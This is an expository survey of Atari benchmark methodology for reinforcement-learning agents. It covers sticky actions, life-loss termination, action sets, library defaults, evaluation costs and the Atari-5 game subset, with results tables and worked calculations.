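Machado and colleagues repeated their five-game experiment with a stickiness of 0.25. The scores are again averages over the last 100 training episodes, with 24 runs for the Brute and Sarsa and 5 for DQN. For comparison, the table includes the scores for random play that Clark and colleagues list.

| Game | Random play | Brute, off | Brute, on | Sarsa, off | Sarsa, on | DQN, off | DQN, on |
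|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 210 | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 363 | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions on, the Brute does little better than random play in any of the five games. In Asterix, its score drops from nearly twice DQN's to a tenth of DQN's. This is strong evidence that sticky actions show when an agent depends on memorised sequences.

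The table also suggests that DQN wasn't memorising action sequences. Its scores changed by 11% at most with sticky actions, so there is little reason to dismiss its older results as memorisation. But both learning agents scored lower in Asterix, Beam Rider and Freeway, and Sarsa also scored lower in the other two games. The reviewers conclude that only the Brute was substantially affected, which understates the effect on Sarsa. Its score fell by 18% in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders, and these drops are very unlikely to be due to chance (Welch's t-test gives *t* ≈ 3.9 and *t* ≈ 7.5). None of DQN's losses is statistically significant, although with only five runs the test could easily miss a loss of 10%.

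### Other ways to add randomness

Researchers had already tried several other methods, and the review gives arguments for and against each. Q\*bert is a useful test case because the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life with a single wrong move near the edge.

| Method | Effect in Q\*bert | Can the Brute still succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| No-op start | full control after the start | yes |
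| Human start | full control after the start | yes |
| Random action noise | a random move near the edge can be fatal | unlikely |
| Random frame skip | the agent can't change a move until the skip ends | unlikely |
| Sticky actions | the agent can usually cancel a move before landing | no |

No-op starts and human starts only change where an episode begins. The game is deterministic from then on, so the Brute can learn a separate action sequence for each starting point. No-op starts of up to 30 steps create only about 30 starting points. Memorizing-NEAT did badly with random starts because it evolved without them, whereas the Brute would train with them. An agent with perfect control can also exploit bugs that depend on exact timing, and Machado and colleagues mention one in Q\*bert.

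Both methods have other drawbacks. Initial no-ops have no effect in Freeway, according to the review. Human starts put the agent in a wider range of situations, but someone has to choose them, and the choice affects the score. For example, an agent that takes over a game of Pong after the opponent has scored can't win by 21 points, as it could in a full game.

Random action noise replaces the agent's choice with any legal action, so it can push Q\*bert's hero off the pyramid at any time. It can greatly lower the score of even a very good agent. When Clark and colleagues tested BTR in Phoenix, its score fell from 330,000 to 194,000 with random actions at 1% of steps, and to 94,000 at 3%. Sticky actions only make the agent continue its previous action for a little longer, so they never introduce a move it didn't choose.

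Random frame skip is the closest alternative to sticky actions. According to the *Atari* documentation for Gym, a widely used software library, each action lasts for a random number of frames between two limits, excluding the upper one. A setting of (2, 5) therefore means two, three or four frames. The chosen action always takes effect at once, but the agent can't respond to anything that happens before the skip ends. Discounting is also awkward because it applies once per decision and decisions vary in length, so a reward one second away counts for more on some occasions than on others.

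A random delay would also make actions start late, but the old move would continue until the delay was over, whatever the agent did in the meantime. With sticky actions, the agent can switch actions at any frame where it is allowed to choose. In Q\*bert, for example, it can switch to doing nothing while its character is still in the air, and the emulator will very probably accept this before the character lands.

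*First return, then explore* (2020), the paper on an exploration method called Go-Explore, uses both sticky actions and no-op starts. Many papers at the time still used no-op starts, which might have posed difficulties that sticky actions do not. Using both made the test at least as hard as the ones in those papers.

### Whether sticky actions make the games harder

One of the reviewers' aims was to keep the games equally difficult for agents that don't rely on determinism. Sarsa's results already cast doubt on whether sticky actions do this, and later papers' results are mixed. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduces a software framework for this kind of research, compares DQN and Rainbow with and without sticky actions. Scores were typically lower with sticky actions, although Rainbow's score in Space Invaders seemed to improve. Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN in both settings.

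MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead with a learned model of the game, seems to score almost as well with sticky actions as without them. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) compares the original version, trained without sticky actions and tested with no-op starts, with a new one trained and tested with sticky actions. The mean human-normalised score went from 2,184% to 2,188%, and the median from 742% to 693%. The paper calls both essentially unchanged, though a gap of 49 percentage points in the median would be noticeable between two competing agents. The new scores also come from a later reimplementation, so sticky actions may not be the only cause of the differences.

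Some of the loss may come from the way an agent records its own actions. Hausknecht and Stone had asked whether the ALE should tell an agent when it overrides the agent's choice. If it doesn't, the agent can learn from a false record, in which it pressed "left" while the emulator was still executing "right". *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes an agent that still beat the human baseline with sticky actions, but there was a gap between its performance with and without them. The paper hypothesises that the gap would be much smaller if sticky actions didn't corrupt the action labels from which part of the agent learns. If so, an interface that reported the executed action could remove part of the extra difficulty without making memorisation any easier.

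Clark and colleagues also trained BTR without sticky actions, but only in a single run, and they advise caution about the result. Their other figures show how much a single run can mislead. In Phoenix, the 95% confidence interval for BTR's average over six runs extends from 282,000 to 377,000 points, which implies a standard deviation between runs of roughly 50,000. If we compare one run without sticky actions to an average of four runs with them, the difference due to chance alone has a 95% range of about

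±1.96 × 50,000 × √(1 + 1/4) ≈ ±110,000 points

or a third of BTR's score. In a game like this, the test could miss a considerable effect of sticky actions, or show one where none exists.

Sticky actions therefore seem to make the games somewhat harder for many agents, though the amount varies by agent. "First return, then explore" reasonably argues that human-level scores should still be possible with this much randomness, because the games were made for people. Sticky actions add a mean delay of 6 milliseconds, which is tiny compared with a person's reaction time. But the extra difficulty usually puts a new agent tested with sticky actions at a disadvantage against older scores obtained without them, as in Wayfarer's comparison. *Muesli* (2021), which introduces another DeepMind agent, handles this sensibly by listing the stickiness next to each agent's score.

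### Randomness that sticky actions leave out

Sticky actions only affect the agent's own controls. Enemies may behave differently as a result, but once the emulator has settled on an action, the game responds as predictably as before. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, argue that an agent which copes with this may still fail under other kinds of uncertainty. They distinguish five:

- noise in the agent's actions, which includes sticky actions
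- random events that don't depend on the agent, such as a brick in Breakout that sometimes survives a hit
- rules that change over time
- images that contain the necessary information in a form the agent has to learn to read
- missing information, such as a hidden half of the screen

Standard ALE experiments already require agents that learn from the screen to interpret images, and many games get harder as the player advances. Random events and hidden information are more clearly missing, and STORI adds them to modified versions of Breakout, Boxing, Gopher and Bank Heist. Barsainyan and colleagues trained two agents, DreamerV3 and STORM, for 100,000 steps on each version. Both agents learn a model of the game and use it to practise.

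We can learn little about sticky actions from the paper's results for noisy actions, even though it uses sticky actions as its example of noisy actions. In the experiments, the software replaced the agent's choice with a random action 30% of the time, and average scores fell by between 53% and 87% across the two agents and four games. Random replacement at that rate is a much harsher disturbance than sticky actions, which cause only an occasional short delay.

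The other tests are more relevant. In Bank Heist, the player drives through a series of mazes and robs banks. When the software hid the maze walls in 75% of frames, STORM's average score dropped from 1,016 to 43, while DreamerV3's rose from 562 to 850. DreamerV3 had learned to stay near the exits and move from maze to maze, robbing nearby banks, so it rarely needed to know where the walls were. Barsainyan and colleagues point out that a high score under uncertainty may come from such a shortcut. DreamerV3's improvement could also be due to chance, because there were only three runs per condition and their scores varied widely.

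They also checked whether the agents' models had learned that random events happen. In one version of Bank Heist, the robber has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of jumping to another city. Over 1,000 steps with the same action, the observed variance was about 300 higher than in the normal game, but the models' predicted variance rose by less than 0.02. This suggests that neither model had learned that the jumps could happen, but the evidence is weak because a test of that length would include only one jump on average.

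Adding more kinds of randomness to a benchmark means deciding, for each game, which events are random, how often they occur and what to hide. Barsainyan and colleagues list possible bias in task selection as one limitation of their work. Bellemare and colleagues had chosen commercial games partly to avoid this kind of bias. Sticky actions preserve more of that advantage because they apply the same rule to every game and have only one number to set.

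## Lives, action sets and software defaults

Options other than sticky actions can also change an agent's score without changing the name of the benchmark. Castro tested four of them on Dopamine's version of DQN: the number of frames skipped, the number of images stacked, the set of available actions, and whether losing a life ends a training episode. Each comparison varied one option, with five runs per setting.

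All four mattered. The tests of frame skip and stacking used Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. Castro shows the results as learning curves, without a table of scores, and describes the effects only as "big" or "large". The experiments are good evidence that readers need to know these settings, but they can't be used to convert a score from one setting to another. To see which way each effect is likely to go, we have to look at how the settings work and at other experiments.

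### Skipping and stacking frames

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, a *Markov decision process*, assumes that the latest state contains everything the agent needs to choose the best action. In the *partially observable* version, which Castro considers the right description of the ALE, the best action may also depend on what the agent saw before. The results for stacking support this view, since earlier images would add nothing if the latest one showed the complete state. The 2015 DQN paper avoids the problem in theory by defining the state as the whole sequence of images and actions since the episode began, but the agent never receives that sequence.

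The frame-skip results are weaker evidence of hidden information, because frame skip affects much more than what the agent can see. The table below assumes a stack of four images and a discount of γ = 0.99. The horizon is 1/(1 − γ) decisions, a common rough measure of how far ahead a discounted agent looks.

| Frame skip | Decisions per second | Time covered by the stack | Horizon in game time | Decisions in 200 million frames |
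|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.07 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 200 million |
| 4 | 15 | 0.23 seconds | 6.7 seconds | 50 million |
| 8 | 7.5 | 0.43 seconds | 13.3 seconds | 25 million |

An agent with a skip of eight can change its action half as often as usual, looks twice as far ahead in game time, and makes half as many decisions in the same number of frames. These differences could raise or lower its score even if it saw the complete state of the game. A researcher testing frame skip would also have to change the discount to keep the horizon constant in game time, to about 0.980 for a skip of eight and 0.9975 for a skip of one.

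### Eight actions or eighteen

In Phoenix, only left, right, down and fire have any effect. The agent can choose one of the three directions or none, with or without fire, which makes eight distinct actions. The other ten of the 18 actions are duplicates, and the minimal action set leaves them out. For example, up-left and down-left both do the same as left.

Duplicates change how often the agent tries each move. When an agent with all 18 actions picks one at random, it goes left a third of the time and right a third of the time, but presses down only a ninth of the time. With the minimal set, it makes each of these moves a quarter of the time. It therefore tries "down" more than twice as often and can learn sooner what that move does.

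The larger set also gives the network more values to estimate. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that an agent that relies on the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to overestimate how well it will do. If all actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate is on average 1.42 standard deviations too high with 8 actions and 1.82 with 18. In Breakout, which has four distinct actions, the increase is from 1.03 to 1.82. A real network probably makes similar errors for duplicate actions, so the difference should be smaller in practice.

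The minimal set therefore makes learning easier in most cases, but it relies on someone having already worked out which actions differ in the particular game. This fits poorly with the aim of the ALE's creators, who wanted to test general agents, although a defender could reply that a human player discovers the same thing after a few seconds with the joystick. Castro points out that minimal sets also give researchers different sets of actions for different games. The reduced set may even vary between modes or difficulty levels of the same game, according to Farama Foundation's *Environments*, part of the current ALE documentation.

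The full action set doesn't fully match the console's controls either. People originally played Pong and Breakout with a paddle, a knob that turns continuously. The ALE translates the knob's movement into separate steps to the left and right, and the continuous version by Farebrother and Castro doesn't yet support paddles.

Researchers sometimes inherit the action set from their software instead of choosing it deliberately. *Dopamine*'s experiments use the minimal set because that is what Gym supplied, though they otherwise follow the settings of the 2018 review. Its published baselines for four agents on 60 games all use the minimal set.

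### The cost of a lost life

DQN learns by moving its estimate for each action towards a target. At most steps, this is

target = reward + γ × (highest estimated value at the next step)

When an episode ends, there is no next step, so the target is just the reward. With life-loss termination, the target is also just the reward every time the agent loses a life.

Suppose an agent's expected discounted return in Breakout is 5 whenever the ball is in play, and that after a miss it takes 30 decisions to get back to this position. If the episode continues after a miss, the expected return falls to 0.99³⁰ × 5 ≈ 3.7, a drop of 1.3. If the episode ends, the return falls to 0, a drop of 5, which is nearly four times as large. The network then has a larger difference to learn between the values of hitting and missing the ball. The two settings give the same result on the last life, when a miss ends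 the episode either way.

*Observe and Look Further* (2018), which introduces an agent that learns partly from human demonstrations, explains that this makes an agent avoid risk. But the effect depends on the agent expecting to score points. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) points out that an agent facing negative rewards will try to end the episode as soon as possible, because getting zero for ending it is better than collecting more negative rewards.

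The best experimental support for life-loss termination comes from Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*. They rebuilt DQN from scratch and found the setting essential for reaching the original scores. In Breakout, the agent learned much faster at first when losing a life ended the episode. The agent without this setting reached similar scores about halfway through training, but its scores varied much more. In Seaquest, a submarine game with longer episodes and more moving objects, life-loss termination gave significantly better results throughout. Their DQN scored 6,309 there with the setting, compared with 5,286 for the original DQN.

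Roderick and colleagues also argue that the extra information is reasonable because many people know the first time they play an Atari game that losing a life is bad, and because it is hard to think of a situation where the best policy would be to lose one. Machado and colleagues recommend against the setting, but concede that agents often struggle to learn what a lost life means if the episode ends only when the game is over.

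Later results for life-loss termination are less favourable. In *Dopamine*'s experiments, also with five runs, it helped in some of the simpler games. According to the paper, earlier work had found it harmful in others, because an agent can't learn the true consequences of losing a life if its experience always stops there. The learning target for losing a life is the same whether the agent has four lives left or none, even though an agent with lives left can still score.

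The setting also affected DQN less than it affected the other agents in these experiments, so it can widen or narrow the gap between two agents even when both use it. Researchers can address this by testing both versions. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024), which studies agents that explore with several sets of value estimates, ends episodes only at game over in its main experiments, then repeats the comparison between two of its agents while ending episodes whenever a life is lost.

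*Dopamine* also shows that changing several settings together can change which agent scores highest. It compares DQN with three of its successors, C51, Rainbow and IQN. In Seaquest, when each agent used its published settings, C51 was far ahead, with Rainbow second and IQN third. Under Dopamine's common settings, IQN led from early in training. The common settings switch on sticky actions and end episodes only at game over. For some agents, they also change the exploration schedule and how often the network updates, so the change in ranking can't be attributed to the episode-ending rule alone.

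### What the endings give away

The main objection to life-loss termination is that it gives the agent information about the goal of the game. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) calls this game-specific knowledge and agrees with Machado and colleagues. Despite their results, Roderick and colleagues also worry that a method that relies on such a strong signal will be difficult to use where none exists, as with real robots.

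Experiments that hide the game score from the agent show how much the end of a life or episode can reveal. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* describes a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays alive and 0 when it dies. This reward is enough for a high score in Breakout, because keeping the ball in play also breaks bricks. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) trained agents on human judgements of their behaviour and found that endings conveyed information about the task even without the reward, so its Atari agents received no signal when they lost a life or when an episode ended. By this reasoning, the game-over signal also conveys information, so the 2018 recommendation reduces the help an agent gets but doesn't remove it.

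Roderick and colleagues object that life-loss termination makes the start of an episode depend on how the agent played before, whereas a Markov decision process has a fixed distribution of starting states. In Breakout, an agent that did well with its last ball begins the next episode with fewer bricks. The agent would have met the same positions if the episode had continued, so this probably matters less in practice than the change in the value of dying, which is a larger departure from the original game.

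### Passing on life information while the game continues

Clark and colleagues distinguish life-loss termination from *life information*. With life information, the software marks a lost life as an ending in the agent's stored experience but doesn't reset the episode. The agent learns from a lower target when it loses a life, and it also gets to practise later parts of the game. If the software restarted the game after each lost life, the agent would only practise with its first life.

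Some software that offers life-loss termination doesn't restart the game when a life is lost. *Dopamine* describes DQN's rule as adding artificial boundaries to the stored experience. Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers*, the documentation for part of a popular training library, says that its version resets the game only when all lives are gone, so that the agent can still reach every state. Life-loss termination differs little from life information in these programs, so a paper needs to state whether losing a life counts as the end of an episode and whether the game then restarts.

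BTR normally trains without life information. To see how much this matters, Clark and colleagues added it on three games, with three runs, and concluded that results with life information can't validly be compared with results without it. The test is too small to estimate a correction for the whole benchmark, but it supports the conclusion because the two kinds of agent learn from different targets and this affects their scores. The finding doesn't mean that life information is a bad way to train an agent. Two agents that both receive it can still be compared, though one may benefit more.

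### From the mathematical problem to the code

Castro uses these settings to make a broader argument about how researchers describe their work. Papers usually define a new algorithm for a Markov decision process and then test it in the ALE, without saying exactly how the two correspond. The obvious correspondence is wrong in every part:

| Part of the mathematical problem | Obvious reading | What the usual software does |
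|---|---|---|
| States | screen images | supplies a stack of four processed images, which show only part of the state |
| Actions | joystick positions and button | offers all 18 or a smaller set for each game |
| Starting states | the game after a reset | waits for a random number of steps, up to 30 |
| Reward | change in score | keeps only whether the score rose or fell |
| Transitions | the emulator's rules | repeats actions and may end the episode at a lost life |

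Castro calls on researchers to state their own version of this table explicitly, but doesn't prescribe a correct one. Without that statement, readers can't tell whether two agents faced the same problem or whether a technique is likely to work elsewhere. Castro also recommends publishing the code, the versions of all libraries, and a full list of hyperparameters. A written version of the table is still useful when the code is available, because readers may otherwise have to trace the same information through several libraries.

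The discount factor should be treated the same way, because agents train on discounted rewards but papers report undiscounted scores. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can choose between two rewards of 1 now and three rewards of 1 after 50 decisions, a little over three seconds later. The second option is worth 3 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 1.8, so the agent should take the first option, even though it gives a lower score. With γ = 0.997, the second option is worth about 2.6, so the agent should wait.

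Clark and colleagues chose 0.997 for BTR for this reason. They argue that at high levels of play, a lower value prevents even an agent that plays optimally under its own objective from scoring the most points. But discounting also helps keep learning stable. *Observe and Look Further* reports that 0.99 was previously the highest value at which learning was stable in all games. It made 0.999 possible by adding a term to the training objective. This extends the horizon from 100 decisions (about 7 seconds) to 1,000 (about 67 seconds).

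Castro therefore asks researchers to report both γ_train, the discount or set of discounts used in training, and γ_eval, the discount used to calculate the reported score. Agents in a comparison may use different values of γ_train, but they must all use the same γ_eval. In the ALE, γ_eval is normally 1, so reporting it changes little. Reporting γ_train is more informative, because two agents with the same score may have learned to look ahead by very different amounts.

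### How defaults divide the field

Many researchers never set these options themselves. They connect their agent to the ALE with a library, usually through a *wrapper*, a layer of code that processes images and actions on the way. Castro found that life-loss termination is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium, the successor to Gym, but on in Stable-Baselines3 and in CleanRL, which uses the Stable-Baselines3 wrappers. It is still off by default in Gymnasium, according to Farama Foundation's *Misc Wrappers*, and a comment in the wrapper's source code says that Machado and colleagues don't recommend turning it on. Stable-Baselines3 still turns it on because, according to its documentation, this helps value estimation.

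Castro lists reward clipping as on by default in Gymnasium, but this appears to be an error, because the documented wrapper has no option for it. A researcher who uses only this wrapper and assumes that it clips rewards would train on unclipped game points.

In Stable-Baselines3, the life-loss option also has side effects. After a lost life, the training program calls a function named "reset", which normally starts a new game but here only advances the existing one by a step. According to the documentation, this can be confusing in evaluation. A test program that doesn't account for it would record the points from one life as the score for a whole game. The library also takes an action automatically after a reset in games that wait for the fire button, so with life-loss termination, an agent playing Breakout doesn't have to learn to launch each new ball. Switching the option off changes both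 the value of losing a life and the skills the agent needs.

The name of the environment determines further settings. Gym and Gymnasium attach a version to the name of each game, and their documentation gives these defaults:

| Version | Frame skip | Sticky actions | Action set |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 25% | minimal |
| v4 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | off | minimal |
| NoFrameskip-v4 | 1 | off | minimal |
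| v5, older documentation | 5 | 25% | all 18 |
| v5, current documentation | 4 | 25% | minimal |

In April 2025, version 0.11 of the ALE cut the registered environments from 960 to 210, keeping only the NoFrameskip-v4 and v5 versions. The Farama Foundation describes NoFrameskip-v4 as the most popular and v5 as following the best practices in the 2018 review. Their sticky-action settings differ, and readers are warned in the documentation to check this setting when they compare training graphs.

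Stable-Baselines3's wrapper is meant to be used only with NoFrameskip-v4. Anyone who combines the two and keeps the other defaults gets life-loss termination and no sticky actions, much as in DQN's 2015 protocol. Someone who uses v5 with Gymnasium's defaults gets sticky actions and episodes that last until the game is over, as the 2018 review recommends. Both setups use the minimal action set, so researchers who want all 18 actions now have to select them explicitly. Other libraries also leave sticky actions off and use the minimal set by default. These include EnvPool, which runs many games in parallel, and, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, the newer OpenEnv.

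Mixing the two systems can multiply their frame skips. The Stable-Baselines3 wrapper repeats each action four times, and a v5 environment also repeats each action for four frames. An agent using both makes one decision every 16 frames, or fewer than four a second. The program can run without an error, and a paper that reports "frame skip 4" would describe each layer correctly but not their combined effect.

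Even the version name doesn't reliably identify the settings. Farama Foundation's older page for Breakout gives the v5 game 18 actions by default, while the current page gives it four. Gym's older documentation also lists a frame skip of five for v5. Some of the older values may be errors, because the release post for ALE 0.7, which introduced the v5 names, already used a frame skip of four and the minimal action set in its example. Two papers that report results on "ALE/Breakout-v5" may have used different settings, and readers can only be sure if the papers list the values.

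## Which games are tested, and what a subset changes

Two papers can use the same settings and still test agents on different games. Bellemare and colleagues drew their 50 test games at random, which kept them from favouring games that suited their methods. Later researchers have mostly copied a set from an earlier paper or put together their own, and these sets range from three games to 60. Much of the variation is due to the computation required, because an agent normally trains from scratch on every game.

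### The sets in use

Two of the common sets come from DQN, which was tested on seven games in 2013 and 49 in 2015. Van Hasselt and colleagues extended the 49 to the usual 57, and the 2018 review covered 60. Smaller sets came from particular lines of research. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and several co-authors sorted the games by difficulty of exploration, and researchers still use the hardest group. In 2020, Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues proposed Atari 100k, which has 26 games and allows about two hours of play on each. The same year, William Fedus and colleagues used 20 games to study how agents learn from stored experience, and DeepMind introduced a "challenging set" of ten games with its agent Agent57.

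| Set | Where it comes from | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 7 games | DQN, 2013 | Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest, Space Invaders |
| 49 games | DQN, 2015 | the seven and 42 more |
| Atari 57 | van Hasselt and colleagues, 2015 | the 49 and Berzerk, Defender, Phoenix, Pitfall, Skiing, Solaris, Surround, Yars' Revenge |
| Hard exploration | Bellemare and co-authors, 2016 | Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Solaris, Venture |
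| Challenging set | Agent57, 2020 | the hard-exploration games and Beam Rider, Pong, Skiing |

The lists for the seven-game, hard-exploration and challenging sets come from Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), who collected them in the preprint of *Atari-5*, which proposes a standard five-game subset. They also list a paper that used only Q\*bert, Pong and Freeway.

Papers differ on which games they label "hard exploration". One paper uses the label for only Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (Pham, Vaze and Chin, 2026) applies it to 14 of the 49 games used to test DQN, because it also counts nine games that are difficult to explore but give frequent rewards. Lintunen and Machado, who tested Wayfarer on the challenging set, describe the games in that set as demanding either hard exploration or long-horizon credit assignment, which means working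 out which much earlier decision led to a reward. Pong is a surprising member of the set, since most published agents easily reach its maximum score.

Papers keep introducing new sets of games, sometimes for purely practical reasons. *MHWA* (October 2026), a paper about an agent that learns from recorded games, started from a suite of 20 games used in earlier work and set five aside to test how well the agent adapts to unfamiliar games. Of the other 15, it had to drop Berzerk, because the original recordings are no longer public and the available version lacks that game. The paper describes the remaining 14 as keeping the mix of easy, medium and hard games. In all 14 the player shoots at enemies or targets, so a good average over them is weak evidence of how well the agent would play maze or sports games.

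### What a full evaluation costs

In the published version of *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2023) estimate the cost of repeating two well-known evaluations on rented Google Cloud machines, with one run on each of the 57 games.

| | Rainbow | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Time on a graphics processor per game | 10 days | 375 hours |
| Time for all 57 games | 13,680 hours | 21,375 hours |
| Cost at standard prices | $35,759 | $110,352 |
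| Cost on machines that the provider may interrupt | $10,670 | $30,673 |

With five runs per game, the standard test would cost about $179,000 for Rainbow and $552,000 for Agent57. Aitchison and colleagues consider their figures lower bounds because these figures exclude tuning and experiments with modified agents. But they had to guess the hardware, and they mention an earlier estimate of five days per game for Rainbow, which would halve its cost. Nagarajan and colleagues needed 2 to 3.5 days per run for DDQL. At that rate, 57 games would take between a fifth and about a third of the hours in the table.

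Longer training has more than cancelled out the fall in computing costs. Agent57 used 90 billion frames, 450 times DQN's 200 million. Aitchison and colleagues write that the number of frames behind the best results grew more than a thousandfold between the two, but they seem to have compared Agent57's frames with DQN's 50 million decisions, which gives a factor of 1,800. An experiment on Agent57's scale is out of reach for most university groups. Of 17 algorithms with full 57-game results on the website Papers with Code, only one came from outside Google or DeepMind. Faster emulators help little, because training the network takes most of the computation.

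Dropping games saves money in direct proportion. At the standard price above, Rainbow on five games costs about $3,100 per run.

### How Atari-5 picks its games

Aitchison and colleagues wanted a small set whose scores predict the median human-normalised score over the full benchmark, which was then the most common summary. They chose it as follows:

1. They collected published scores for 116 algorithms and kept the 62 with results on at least 40 of the 57 games. They dropped Surround because too few of these algorithms had a score for it.
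2. They converted each score to a human-normalised percentage *x* and took a logarithm, φ(x) = log₁₀(1 + max(0, x)). Scores below random play count as zero.
3. For every possible set of five games, they fitted a linear regression that predicts an algorithm's median from its five scores:

φ(median) ≈ c₁φ(x₁) + c₂φ(x₂) + … + c₅φ(x₅)

4. They rejected any set that needed a negative weight *c*. For the others, they measured the error by ten-fold cross-validation, which means fitting the weights on nine-tenths of the algorithms, predicting the rest, and repeating this for each tenth. The set with the lowest mean squared error won.

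There are 3,819,816 ways to choose five games from 56. The search took roughly an hour on an ordinary 12-core machine, at about 1,000 regressions a second.

The logarithm keeps games with very high scores from dominating the regression. Going from 100% to 200% adds 0.30, and so does going from 1,000% to 2,000%. It also magnifies differences between low scores. An agent that improves from 0% to 10% gains 1.04, as much as one that improves from 100% to about 1,100%.

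The selected set is Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. Castro used the same five games for the frame-skip and stacking experiments. The next table gives each regression's R² (the share of the variation in the log medians that it accounts for) and the average error of its predicted median.

| Set | Number of games | R² | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari-1 (Name This Game) | 1 | 0.864 | 27.4% |
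| Atari-3 (Battle Zone, Name This Game, Phoenix) | 3 | 0.976 | 13.7% |
| Atari-5 | 5 | 0.984 | 10.4% |
| Atari-10 | 10 | 0.992 | 7.2% |
| DQN's games from 2013 | 7 | 0.756 | 38.9% |

One well-chosen game therefore predicts the median better than DQN's seven. Several of the seven help little in predicting it. In Pong, for example, most agents get similar scores because the score is capped. Aitchison and colleagues chose Name This Game by finding the best five games, then the best three of those, and then the best one of the three, so that a researcher who starts with one game can add more later. In a separate comparison of single games, with slightly different regressions, Zaxxon was the best predictor, with an R² of 0.903. Name This Game is convenient because an agent's percentage there is close to its median without any conversion.

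A game that predicts poorly alone can still be useful in a set. Double Dunk is among the four worst single predictors, yet it belongs to the best set of five, presumably because it adds information that the other four games don't. It is awkward to depend on because its human and random reference scores are so close together.

Atari-10 adds Amidar, Bowling, Frostbite, Kung Fu Master and River Raid to Atari-5. It improves the estimate of the median and can also be used to predict scores on individual games. Regressions on its ten scores account for 80.0% of the variation in log scores across the whole benchmark, compared with 71.5% for Atari-5. This works because agents rank similarly on many games. The most closely correlated pair is Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, which have nearly the same rules. Skiing, by contrast, has correlations of about −0.5 with Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and River Raid.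 It gives the whole score at the end of an episode, and an agent can easily learn to race downhill and ignore the penalties for missed flags.

### What a five-game score can miss

Ideally, the better agent would always get the higher summary score. Aitchison and colleagues prove that no subset of games can guarantee this, even when "better" means scoring at least as high in every game and higher in at least one. Suppose agents A and B have equal scores in every game except one outside the subset, where A scores higher. A is the better agent, but both have the same scores in the subset and so receive the same summary score.

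At most, a subset can guarantee that an agent that scores lower on every game in it won't be ranked higher. A weighted sum guarantees this if no weight is negative, so the search rejected negative weights. A more flexible model, such as a neural network, might predict the median more accurately but could rank the worse agent higher.

This guarantee covers few real comparisons, because it applies only when one agent is at least as good in every game. DDQL beats Double DQN in 48 of 57 games, but the guarantee doesn't apply because of the other nine. The median over all 57 games has a similar weakness. It doesn't change when an agent improves in a game but its score there stays below the median.

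The 10.4% error for Atari-5 is an average, so the estimates for many agents are off by more. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are independent between agents, an average error of 10.4% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 13%, or about 18% for the ratio of two agents' estimates. One agent's estimate would have to be some 40% higher than another's before we could be reasonably sure that its true median is higher too. Similar agents need a smaller gap, because their errors tend to go in the same direction. Even so, the published examples include a reversal. IQN has a higher median than Rainbow (237% versus 227%) but a lower Atari-5 score (215% versus 225%).

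The high R² is compatible with such mistakes because the 62 algorithms differ so much. Rainbow's median is 227% and MuZero's is 2,041%, and a model that separates agents this far apart will have a high R² even if it often misorders agents with similar scores. The cross-validated error is probably somewhat too low. It is the lowest of nearly four million, so it is partly the result of luck, like the score of the best checkpoint. Aitchison and colleagues also note in the preprint that some algorithms appear in the data several times in different configurations, so cross-validation can test the weights on an agent closely related to one used to set them.

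A fairer test uses a paper that was not in the data. Aitchison and colleagues searched the papers accepted at a 2022 conference and chose the first that reported results on enough games. That paper introduced an agent called C2D and compared it with three others.

| Agent | Median over the games in the paper | Atari-5 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| C51 | 109% | 96% |
| IQN | 129% | 95% |
| C2D | 133% | 111% |
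| Rainbow | 147% | 118% |

Every estimate is too low, by 18.9% on average. The errors are fairly consistent, so the ratios between agents are more accurate, with an average error of 6.7% when each agent's score is divided by Rainbow's. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the paper's results would not have changed materially, since C2D still beats C51 and IQN and loses to Rainbow.

Atari-5 preserves the order of the algorithms better than the margins between them. C2D's median is only 3% higher than IQN's over the full set but 17% higher on Atari-5, which makes C2D look like a much clearer improvement than it was. IQN's 18% lead over C51 disappears. A single paper can't show how often this happens, but a correct ranking isn't enough to make the two evaluations interchangeable. Aitchison and colleagues recommend comparing Atari-5 scores only with other Atari-5 scores, never with medians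 over the full set.

They also advise against using the weights when the environment settings differ from those used for the original 62 algorithms. They tested this on Go-Explore, which had a time limit of 400,000 frames per episode rather than 108,000. The estimated median was 1,620%, 12% above the true median of 1,446%. The small error surprised them, because a longer limit can change what a game requires. In the shooting game Demon Attack, for example, an agent with little time has to take risks, whereas one with plenty of time does better by staying alive.

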